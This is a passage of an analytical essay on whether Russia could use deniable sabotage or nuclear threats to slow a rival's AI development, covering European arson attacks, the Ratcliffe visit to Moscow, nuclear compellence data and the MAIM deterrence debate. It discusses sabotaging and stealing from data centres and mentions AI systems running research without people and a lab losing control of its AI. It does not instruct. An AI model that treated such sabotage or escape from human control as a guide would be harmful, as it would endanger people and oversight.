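Sabotage is also a way to gather information. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote RUSI's study of disposable agents, said that even failed attacks create fear, use up security resources and test how governments respond, according to The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026). Schelling described the same tactic, in which a state tests a commitment with a small intrusion it can pass off as an accident, then goes further if nobody objects. RUSI's *Russia is Losing* says Europe has not set clear thresholds for such attacks and still treats many of them as isolated crimes. Russia has therefore had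 many chances to learn what Europe will tolerate.

Vague limits also create risk for the attacker. Schelling noted that a defender who sometimes reacts more strongly than expected can discourage small intrusions. Russia could not have been sure that Germany would answer the Leipzig attack only with diplomatic measures.

A third possible aim is to prepare for war. The Western officials who described the Svalbard exercise said it simulated using the new technology in a conflict with NATO. Russia would want to keep its methods secret for a war, but a coercer would want the victim to know about them. An operation that serves one aim well may therefore harm the other.

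These explanations are plausible, but together they could make any result count as a success. If aid falls, Russia has intimidated Europe; if aid rises, it has raised Europe's costs; and if police stop an attack, it has tested their response. A fair judgement must also count Russia's losses, such as consulates, agents and some of its ability to deny the next attack. On that basis, the campaign has been inexpensive harassment with some military value, and a poor way to change European policy.

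### The CIA director in Moscow

CIA Director John Ratcliffe flew to Moscow on 25 August 2026, according to Meduza's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe made an unannounced visit to Moscow* (2026). Germany had not yet blamed Russia for the failed attack at Leipzig/Halle three weeks earlier. Two people familiar with the visit told Reuters that Ratcliffe went partly to warn Russian intelligence officials against escalating sabotage in Europe (MarineLink).

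Other accounts of the trip's purpose differ. CBS News' *CIA Director John Ratcliffe warned Russia not to attack NATO* reports a broader warning, prompted by American assessments that Russia might test the alliance. This is compatible with the Reuters account, since severe sabotage would be one way to test it. ABC News' *CIA director warned Russia not to attack NATO countries during Moscow trip* (2026) reports that Ratcliffe also raised Iran. Trump called the trip "semi-routine" and denied that it concerned Iran or Russian aggression against NATO. The Kremlin said that Ratcliffe had been in contact with Russian intelligence agencies but had not met Putin.

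Russia had denied responsibility for sabotage in Europe, yet the head of the CIA came to Moscow to discuss it. Russia could regard that visit as a gain. Matthews (2026), in *What was the CIA doing in Moscow?*, calls it the first visit to the Kremlin by a US cabinet-level official in six months. A government that wants to be treated as a great power may value such attention for its own sake, and may also conclude that more sabotage would bring more visits.

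The meeting also gave Russian officials a chance to explain privately what they wanted and what they would stop doing in return, while their government continued to deny everything in public. Doing so would supply the missing demand. A state that wanted to bargain over AI could use the same channel.

But Ratcliffe reportedly delivered an American threat meant to deter Russia, and no account of the visit mentions an American offer in return for less sabotage. Russia also did not need a campaign of arson to be heard, because Ratcliffe already spoke regularly by telephone to Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Matthews. An additional conversation is worth something to Moscow, but much less than a change in policy.

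Britain and Norway had already tried a similar approach. They took their findings about the Arctic exercise to Moscow to show that they knew about the new technology, and hoped this would make Russia hesitate to use it. Secrecy can therefore help both attackers and defenders to coerce, because a victim can privately show the attacker that its denials have failed without having to retaliate in public.

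It is unclear whether the warnings worked. Matthews recalls that an earlier CIA director, William Burns, went to Moscow in November 2021 to warn Putin against invading Ukraine, and Russia invaded three months later. The arson attack on a Starlink station near Warsaw came after Ratcliffe's visit. If Poland is right to blame Russian intelligence, Ratcliffe's warning did not end the sabotage, though it could have prevented something worse. CSIS had already concluded, because attacks had grown earlier, that the West had failed to coerce Russia into stopping them. So open threats from a much stronger alliance have had little more visible success than Russia's deniable ones.

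The visit also shows how hard it is to keep a private bargain secret. American news organisations were reporting its purpose by the following day. A government that secretly gave in to a saboteur would run the same risk, and if exposed would look both weak and dishonest. Denial may therefore give an elected government less room to back down quietly than the theory suggests.

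## What can nuclear threats achieve against a rival's AI programme?

A nuclear threat avoids the main difficulty of deniable attacks, because the target knows who is making it and the threatening state can say exactly what it wants. However, such a threat is hard to make credible. Russian missiles could destroy any data centre in the United States within about half an hour of launch, but American missiles would soon land in Russia too, and few governments would expect the Kremlin to accept that to stop a training run.

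### Defending a country and making demands

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, consider nuclear weapons useful for self-defence but of little use for compellence, which means forcing a rival to change its policy. An attacker has good reason to take nuclear threats seriously when the government making them faces invasion or overthrow and has little left to lose. Threats meant to change a rival's policy are less credible because the government making them usually expects to survive a refusal. A state that carried out such a threat could face sanctions, isolation and new alliances against it, and might prompt other countries to build nuclear weapons. If the target also had nuclear weapons, the state would risk its own destruction.

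They add that nuclear weapons can't do much of what coercers want, since incinerating a city doesn't help anyone take it over or rescue hostages there. A laggard would not have this problem, because it would want to disable the rival's machines, not capture them. But cheaper weapons can do that too, as the drone strikes on Amazon and Yandex showed. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, point out that a target may doubt a nuclear threat if the threatening state has a less risky way to get what it wants. Russia has few conventional ways to attack data centres deep inside the United States, so this doubt applies less there than in Europe.

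A nuclear strike would also be out of proportion to most disputes over AI. It could kill many thousands of people to stop machines that may also process payments and hospital records. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a dispute over something that both sides value, but not enough to launch a nuclear attack. They may still fight a conventional war over it, and that war could get out of control. A dispute over an AI campus would probably fit this model, so the rival would have more reason to fear an accident or uncontrolled escalation than a deliberate strike.

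Another problem is deciding what the rival must stop. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its offensive weapons from Cuba under United Nations supervision. The missiles could be counted, and American aircraft could photograph them leaving. AI development has no such clear limit, because models improve gradually and the same accelerators can train a chatbot or a military system. A developer could also continue at another site, using copies of its model. A limit on the size of data centres would be easier to check from aircraft or satellites, but it would also restrict ordinary cloud services, and developers would learn to do more with the machines they were allowed to keep.

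Schelling suggested that a state can make an otherwise unconvincing threat more believable by "leaving something to chance". For example, it might put its nuclear forces on alert, raising the risk of a war that neither side wants. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that leaders dislike giving up control and rarely do this. The tactic would also work poorly for a demand to halt AI development, because the halt would have to last for years, whereas the Soviet Union could remove its missiles from Cuba within weeks. The laggard would need to keep the danger high throughout, or raise it again whenever it suspected cheating.

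### Counting threats and crises

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested their argument on 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. In each one, a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force, in words or through military moves. They left out demands by states already at war with the target. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. States made some threats jointly, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

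| Comparison | Success with nuclear weapons or a nuclear monopoly | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Same, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |

After adjustment for conventional strength, the stakes, past conflict and other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was not statistically significant. The authors therefore conclude that nuclear weapons do not help with compellence, but not that they harm it. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded only ten times, in seven crises. Only two of those crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, involved even an implied nuclear threat.

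Kroenig (2013) reached a very different conclusion in the same journal issue. He argues that a state with a larger arsenal than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one and is more likely to get its way. He found that states with a nuclear advantage won crises more often. His main test covered 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises, according to Downes and Glaser.

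Each side has serious objections to the other's data. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85 per cent of the cases in the crisis database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The database lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States made no demand of Moscow. Kroenig answers that their data produce bizarre results. In their data, even conventional military strength does not seem to help a challenger, and weaker states do better in some versions of the analysis.

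Kroenig's finding may also depend on how researchers analyse a small number of cases. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data and found that weapons that can survive an attack mattered more than a larger arsenal, but they advise against drawing strong conclusions even from their own result. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the theory of superiority incoherent and its use of history selective.

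Even if Kroenig is right, Russia would gain little leverage over the United States, because the two countries' arsenals are about the same size. Russia has far more warheads than China, the other leader in AI, but it depends on China for trade and hopes to get chips from it.

Most of the cases in both studies do not involve nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser counted such threats in only 6 of the 50 cases they identified in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's. They searched for every demand for change since 1945 that a state had backed with an open or implied nuclear threat. They found ten, and judge that three plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan in August 1945, Kennedy's threat over Cuba, and one of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

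None of the three successes was a simple victory. The Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in the same week as the atomic bombings, and Kennedy made concessions to Moscow to end the Cuban missile crisis. The 30 per cent success rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only ten threats. No state used any of the ten threats to demand that a rival give up a technology it was developing on its own territory.

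### The threats that nobody sees

States choose when to make threats and what to demand, so the threats researchers can count are not a random sample. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva shows how this selection effect could mislead both sides of the debate. Suppose a strong state could win 80 per cent of a disputed territory by force, and a weak one only 20 per cent. The strong state demands 90 per cent and the weak one 30 per cent, and each gets its way half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains three times as much territory from each success. Neither study measures the size of the demands, so neither can show how much more a state can gain with nuclear weapons.

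Downes and Glaser also argue that a state that knows it is weaker or cares less will usually give way early, before anyone makes a nuclear threat. The opponents that remain tend to be evenly matched, so the outcome depends on how far each shows it is willing to go. However, they expect a large nuclear advantage to help when a threat surprises the target, because the target did not consider it when deciding to stand firm.

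Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for selection effects, since nuclear powers' low success rate would be misleading if they made threats only in the hardest cases. But only 51 per cent of nuclear powers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states. A statistical model that also estimated which states make threats gave similar results. These checks do not account for the size of demands or the kinds of state that build nuclear weapons. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* notes that such states may be unusually ambitious or located in dangerous regions.

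The figures therefore do not show whether a nuclear arsenal adds a little leverage or none. The selection argument is more helpful on AI. American leaders already know that Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, and American companies are building data centres anyway. The leaders would learn nothing new from a general reminder of the arsenal. To change American plans, Moscow would have to convince them that it cared far more about AI than they had assumed.

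### Russia's signals over Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is a more recent test than either dataset. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) summarises a study of more than 400 nuclear-related statements and actions by both sides between autumn 2021 and January 2025. Most of the Russian ones were meant to make people fear that the war could get out of control, and were not explicit threats.

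The table lists some of Russia's warnings and what Western governments then did. The warnings come from *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (Minic, 2025).

| Western step | Russian signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sending troops to fight | Putin's speech of 24 February 2022, which hinted at nuclear use | NATO did not intervene directly |
| Sanctions | Nuclear forces put on a "special combat duty regime", 27 February 2022 | Went ahead and grew |
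| Long-range missiles | Foreign ministry called them a "red line", September 2022 | Britain sent some in May 2023 and the United States in October; Washington allowed strikes inside Russia in November 2024 |
| Heavy tanks | Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, warned that defeat could trigger nuclear war, January 2023 | Germany and the United States agreed to send tanks six days later |
| F-16 fighter jets | Sergei Lavrov spoke of "catastrophic consequences", July 2023 | First jets arrived in summer 2024 |

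CNA (2025), an American research organisation, concludes that Russia deterred the West from intervening directly but could not compel it to stop arming Ukraine. On this reading, the threats failed at the task that most resembles a demand to halt an AI programme. They may also deserve less credit for deterring intervention than this suggests, because Washington had said before Putin's speech that it would not send forces, as Minic points out.

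Others think the threats worked better than this. Idarand (2025), in *For as Long as It Works*, argues that Western governments set themselves red lines and hesitated over aid, with serious consequences. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* also credits the intimidation with some results, and Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, finds that it constrained military aid to some extent. If they are right, Ukraine waited longer for missiles and jets, and for permission to use them freely, while Russia fortified the land it had taken.

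Both readings fit the table, because a step can be late and still go ahead. It is much harder to say how much of the delay was due to fear of nuclear war, because Western armies were also short of equipment, Ukrainian pilots needed training, and some governments worried about conventional escalation. Fear of nuclear war probably mattered most in decisions that needed little preparation, such as letting Ukraine use missiles it already had to strike targets inside Russia.

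If nuclear threats caused a similar delay in AI, making a leading country hesitate for a year, a country that was behind would gain far more than it could by cutting power to a data centre for 100 hours. But hesitating over Ukraine did Western governments little direct harm, since Ukrainians bore most of the consequences. An American government that slowed its own AI companies would be giving up an advantage, possibly to China.

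The threats also became less effective as Russia repeated them. *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, calls ambiguity "a wasting asset". Vague warnings restrained Western governments in 2022, but by 2024 Ukraine had struck Crimea and parts of Russia without provoking the response Moscow had implied. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* adds that Donald Trump imposed his first major sanctions on Russia in October 2025. This is weaker evidence, because the article attributes his earlier restraint to hopes of a peace deal.

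Russia tried to restore its credibility. In November 2024 it published a doctrine that lowered the threshold for nuclear use, and fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Its nuclear forces held another suddenly announced exercise in May 2026. Matlé and Rácz (2026), in *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*, link that month's signals to Russian setbacks in the war. CSIS's *The Long Shadow* found the same pattern in the first 18 months of the war. If Russia makes threats whenever it is doing badly, its opponents may take them as a sign that they are succeeding.

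Russia's conventional missile attacks on Ukraine have also weakened one of its nuclear options, a single demonstration strike, which some Russian strategists have proposed to frighten an enemy into stopping. Minic reports that Ukraine's air defences shot down about 83 per cent of incoming missiles on an average day, including types that can carry nuclear warheads. A single missile might therefore be shot down, and a larger attack would be much more likely to start the war that the demonstration is meant to prevent.

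### If AI threatened a state's survival

Nuclear threats are most likely to give a state leverage over a rival's AI programme when the state believes that the AI will soon be able to disarm it. Russia's nuclear deterrent relies partly on submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy would struggle to find and destroy all at once. If an AI system could locate them, plan the attack and help to intercept the few missiles that survived, Russia would lose its protection against invasion or blackmail. It is uncertain whether AI will ever be able to do this, but Russia's threat becomes more credible as soon as its leaders believe that AI will and the rival knows they believe it.

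Much of Downes and Glaser's reasoning supports this argument. They expect nuclear threats to be more credible when a state has vital interests at stake, and think moral or political objections to using nuclear weapons would then restrain it less. A nuclear threat could also surprise leaders who regard a data centre as a commercial project. Russia would need to convey that it cares more than its rival had realised. A surprise threat can reveal this, even though it does not change the military balance when two arsenals are roughly equal.

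The nearest precedent for threatening a rival's strategic technology dates from 1969, when the Soviet Union demanded that China return to talks after deadly border clashes. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China still refused. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real facilities. The director of the CIA leaked the enquiry, Chinese leaders came to fear an imminent attack, and Beijing agreed to negotiate.

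The Soviet Union only got China to hold talks, and China conceded nothing in them. The Soviet Union was threatening China's nuclear programme but didn't ask China to give it up, which would have been a far greater demand. Moscow also believed it could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike, whereas Russia could not expect to destroy the US arsenal that way.

Russia has also threatened countries over missile defence, which it said endangered its deterrent. In 2008 a Russian general said that Poland was exposing itself to attack by agreeing to host American interceptors, and in 2015 Russia warned that Danish warships could become nuclear targets if Denmark joined the system. The United States dropped one version of the plan in 2009 but later built interceptor sites in Romania and Poland. Minic argues that the system never threatened Russia's ability to strike, so this is not a full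 test of the survival argument. Russia has called missile defence a grave danger and the war in Ukraine existential. A state that exaggerates dangers in this way can weaken its own case, because a rival may not recognise a later claim as sincere.

Timing is a greater difficulty. While the AI system is still in training, nobody can be sure it will work, and a nuclear attack would trade a possible future danger for almost certain destruction now. Once the system works, the threat may come too late. A frightened state could also choose safer responses, such as building more missiles or hiding them better. And if AI could disarm a nuclear power, Washington, as the leader, would be less willing to stop for fear that Beijing might get there first.

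The survival argument therefore makes a nuclear threat more believable but doesn't make it likely to succeed. A government that fears being disarmed and cannot get its rival to stop may still attack, even though it expects to suffer terribly.

### A cap on retaliation

Nuclear weapons could help a state that is behind in AI even if it never threatened to use them over AI. If it sabotaged a rival's data centres, fear of nuclear war might limit how hard the rival hit back. This follows from the stability–instability paradox, which the American political scientist Glenn Snyder discussed in 1965. When two states can each survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war, so both may feel safer fighting smaller conflicts. Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* traces a clear statement of the paradox to the British strategist Basil Liddell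 Hart in 1956.

Snyder was less certain than many who cite him. Arms Control Wonk (2010), an arms control blog, notes that his essay adds that "one could argue precisely the opposite". Leaders who fear that a small clash could become a nuclear war may avoid small clashes too. A saboteur needs its victim to fear escalation more than the saboteur does. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) stresses that the chance of escalation depends on decision-makers' perceptions, which can change. If the victim became sure that nuclear war was impossible, the saboteur could no longer rely on its arsenal for protection.

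Most of the European countries that suspect Russian sabotage have no nuclear weapons of their own. Park argues in *Nuclear Opportunism* that the paradox can still apply if a country's allies have them. The balance between those allies and the country's enemy creates a "strategic ceiling" that keeps a war from spreading but lets it continue at a lower level.

Europe's response to sabotage is consistent with such a ceiling. Germany and Poland closed consulates, posted guards and prosecuted recruits, but did not attack Russia. Yet they might have done the same if Russia had no nuclear weapons, because most of the attacks did limited damage, some were hard to attribute, and NATO decides by consensus. The number of deaths may matter as much as whether the sponsor has nuclear weapons. In 2011 the United States accused Iranian officials of plotting to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington. It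 responded with charges and sanctions, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons. In 1986 it bombed Libya ten days after an attack on a Berlin nightclub killed American soldiers.

India's experience with Pakistan suggests that nuclear weapons do cap retaliation, but that the cap can rise. India blames Pakistan for supporting militants who attack it, and both countries have nuclear weapons. After an attack on its parliament in 2001, India sent 800,000 troops towards the border but did not invade. In 2019, after a bombing killed 40 Indian police, it carried out an air strike inside Pakistan. In 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, it struck nine sites, and the two countries fought for four days. Pakistan's arsenal may have helped to prevent a full-scale war, but it did not prevent retaliation, which became heavier over time.

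Ukraine has gone further, despite having no nuclear weapons. Besides its strikes on Yandex, it had damaged or destroyed between a tenth and a fifth of Russia's strategic and long-range bombers by late 2025, according to Minic. Some of those aircraft can carry nuclear missiles. Russia's nuclear arsenal restrained Ukraine's allies more than Ukraine, since the allies limited for years how Ukraine could use the weapons they supplied.

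A state that sabotaged AI infrastructure would probably be less protected from retaliation the more damage it did. An American president might leave a burned substation to the police, but would find that much harder if an attack killed dozens of people or stopped a programme the government considered vital. Even then, the president could respond well below the nuclear level by disabling Russian data centres, tightening sanctions or sending Ukraine more missiles. Escalating in reply would be as risky for Russia as for America, which has its own nuclear arsenal.

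## Would a threat of sabotage restrain the state that leads in AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case that the threat of sabotage could restrain a state that leads in AI. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The name suggests two well-matched rivals, and most of the debate since March 2025 has been about the United States and China. Russia is a harder case because it has little AI of its own to lose or give up.

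### How MAIM should work

A state would provoke sabotage by trying to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had such AI, it might invent weapons its rivals could not match, or even disarm those rivals. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would still be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to act before such a project succeeds, however peaceful its owner claims to be.

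They are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could catch up.

Rivals would begin by spying on the leading state's AI project. They could then sabotage it covertly, launch open cyberattacks on it or, as a last resort, strike its data centres. They could also threaten things unrelated to AI. If the leader knows its rivals can do all this, it should hold back from the most dangerous projects, and the two sides might then agree on inspections.

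A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to sabotage an AI project before anyone finishes it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. If the threat fails to persuade the leading state, the sabotage might still stop the project.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, sets out the assumptions behind the argument that a threat of sabotage would restrain the leading state. The argument assumes that superintelligence would let the leader dominate other states, that the state that is behind would rather risk war than be dominated, and that the leader would rather slow down than fight. Wildeford and Delaney had China in mind as the state that is behind. If that state is Russia, the last assumption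 is much weaker, because the United States could lose its lead to China by slowing down in response to a Russian threat.

### Russia in China's place

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a balance based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI work and sabotage it. Russia only partly meets these conditions.

Russia could find the largest American data centres, which take years to build and are visible from space. But Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips and buildings are an unreliable guide to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers spent on comparable models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Russia has lost many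 of the engineers who could interpret the intelligence its spies collect, so it would probably miss more of this progress than the Americans did.

American companies have recently made it a little easier for Moscow to track their progress. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text, and acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic released its own record on 4 December. But the companies keep their most revealing information secret. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found most informative. Moscow can learn from public sources that American AI is speeding up, but it would find it much harder to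 learn that a particular laboratory was a month away from something dangerous.

Reaching the sites is a bigger problem. The suspected sabotage campaign has been mostly in Europe, while about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that even the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr works at RAND, an American research organisation that has published several criticisms of MAIM.

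Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker could achieve a lot without hitting hundreds of targets. They describe security at most AI laboratories as lax, and the supply of the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. China is much better placed than Russia to block that supply, because the leading chips come from Taiwan. Russia's most plausible way into American AI projects is hacking, but Russian hackers have needed six months to a year to prepare their larger operations against Ukraine, and they lost control of the most damaging one.

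Russia also probably could not do enough damage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and even the permanent loss of one site in three might delay a model by only weeks. Russia would have to hit several developers, more than once, to hold back the leading country as a whole.

A victim of Russian sabotage could retaliate against targets other than AI projects. The United States could not deter Russia by threatening a Russian superintelligence project, since there isn't one, but Ukraine's strikes on Yandex showed how much ordinary life in Russia depends on a few data centres.

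The same weakness leaves Russia with little to offer. China could promise to slow its programme if the United States slowed down too, and each would get something it wanted. A Russian promise to stay behind would be worth almost nothing to Washington. Russia's threat would therefore have the most effect if China made the same demand, but China's threat might then be enough on its own.

### Would the leader stop?

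Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised the more basic objection that a state loses roughly as much by halting its AI programme under threat as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

Let V be the value to the leader of finishing its AI project, p the chance that sabotage destroys it, and L any further loss that the sabotage would bring, such as wasted money or a wider war. On average, continuing is worth (1 − p)V − pL, while stopping is worth zero. The leader therefore does better to stop only if L is greater than V(1 − p)/p.

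| Chance that sabotage destroys the project | Further loss needed to make stopping worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 0.11 times the project's value |
| 50% | More than the project's value |
| 30% | More than 2.3 times the project's value |
| 10% | More than 9 times the project's value |

If sabotage is almost certain to succeed, even a modest further loss is enough to deter the leading state, and MAIM is plausible. Russia's chance of destroying an American project is probably much lower, nearer the bottom of the table, where the further loss must be several times the value of the project. If the United States believed that the project would secure its future, a few burned buildings would not be a large enough loss. Only a war might be, so a Russian threat of sabotage would work mainly through the fear that sabotage could lead to war.

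The calculation leaves out some easier concessions. The leader could drop only the riskiest part of its research, or accept inspections, and keep most of the programme's value. Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on this when they suggest tying threats to an intelligence recursion, so that developers have a reason to choose safer methods. They add that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. That may be true, but it would delay the research without the government agreeing to any limits.

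They also argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer no matter who carries it out. If so, deniable attacks would be more useful against AI developers than they have been against European support for Ukraine. A developer can plan for anonymous sabotage as it plans for storms, but a risk that falls equally on cautious and reckless projects gives nobody a reason to be cautious. To deter a particular kind of research, saboteurs would have to hit the projects that pursued it and spare the others, consistently enough for developers to notice. That would take better intelligence and more reliable agents than Russia has shown in Europe.

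### Where is the line?

No event in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because the leading state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems build the next generation without human help, is a usable red line. They think rivals would be clearly justified in disrupting it.

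By that standard, nobody had crossed the line by late 2026, but developers were gradually getting closer to it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's models had improved at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. A lagging state that objected now would seem to be objecting to ordinary software work, but if it waited until the research needed no people, it might have little time left to act.

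How little time rivals would have to respond is disputed. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, which would be too fast. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Even a few months would give Russia little time to notice the change, believe it and prepare an attack on another continent.

Vagueness may make a threat more effective. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have said they might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "severe", and that no rival has tested them by taking down the American power grid. Rivals may have had other reasons not to try. Russia's vague nuclear warnings over Ukraine, however, lost force with repetition.

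The AI companies might set clearer limits themselves. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. A foreign government could then demand that Washington enforce limits American companies had proposed, which Washington would find easier to accept than limits set by Moscow. But loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Foreign governments would also have to trust the companies' own calculations.

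False alarms on either side could be as dangerous as missed warnings. Arnold imagines the United States sabotaging a Chinese national cloud service because it mistook large chip purchases for signs of a superintelligence project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that governments may mistake a failure in an AI-enabled military system for a hostile act. Similarly, if Russia had threatened American AI projects, officials might suspect Russia every time a substation burned down or a training run failed.

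### Self-defence or blackmail?

Rehman and his colleagues call threats to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the bid for superintelligence. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and rivals that threaten its project are defending themselves. They expect international norms to change as governments come to see the danger.

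The leading state is more likely to believe a threat, and its allies are more likely to urge restraint, if they think the other side has a real grievance. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. The attacks of 2026 made data centres familiar targets in war, but did not make training a model look like aggression. Russia would also be unconvincing as a defender of the balance of power, because it has invaded a neighbour and, according to several European governments, sent arsonists and bombs into their countries.

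The RAND paper's main concern is what would happen if both sides took the threats seriously. Each would study the other's research with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that clearer warnings and inspections would make MAIM safer. Their reply is fair if states would sabotage each other anyway, but less persuasive if talk of sabotage makes a doubtful option seem normal.

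Their essay suggests that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. On this view, Russia would be dangerous because MAIM had not worked for it, rather than because it could take part in MAIM. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise advises the United States to prepare for threats, including nuclear ones, from any nuclear-armed adversary that thinks an American project is close to decisive superiority.

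There are good reasons to doubt that the AI race would lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a US or Chinese attack on a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless as hard to imagine, unless an intelligence explosion were obvious. It adds that many politicians would dismiss the danger as science fiction. The newsletter Import AI reports that a RAND study of preventive attack similarly concluded that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Some Russian officials and executives talk as if they believe in it and speak of nuclear-like power, but so far this has led to requests for chips and electricity.

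Russia also has more time than a country without nuclear weapons, because the leading state could not dominate it without first reducing the harm from Russian retaliation to an acceptable level. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the technical conditions for this as demanding, and the leading state would not meet them on the day it finished training a new model. If Russia's leaders understood that, they would have less reason to risk everything to stop one project.

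### What is a delay worth as AI speeds up?

Even if Russia could not persuade the leader to stop, it might hope to gain time, and the leader may now lose more progress from a week's delay than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. OpenAI had tested each model on the same sample of the company's own code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Until early 2026 the models' loss, or prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

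This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training made the models far more capable. The test sample was also small. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all its accumulated research at once. If so, some of the jump is catching up and may not continue. The twofold increase that METR found at Anthropic is probably a better guide for now, because it concerns what the models can do.

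Suppose the leader makes twice as much progress each month as before, while the laggard continues at the old pace. If an attack stops the leader for 45 days, it loses the equivalent of 90 days of progress at the old pace. Meanwhile, the laggard closes the gap by 45 days of progress at that pace. Once the leader resumes work, it restores the original gap within another 45 days. The leader is still behind where it would have been without the attack, but the laggard is no closer to catching up than it was before the attack.

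A delay might matter more near the end of the race. If recursive self-improvement took six months to produce superintelligence, a 45-day delay would equal a quarter of that time. China is perhaps six months behind, so such a delay could help decide which country reached superintelligence first. A country three years behind would still be too far behind to catch up, and could benefit only by using the time for something other than research.

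Russia could try to steal an American model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely do this if it wanted to, and Russia's intelligence services might manage it too. A stolen model would spare Russia years of training, but Russia would still need the chips to run thousands of copies, and the model would soon be out of date unless Russia could keep stealing new ones. Theft also does not require sabotage, and sabotage might lead the victim to tighten its security.

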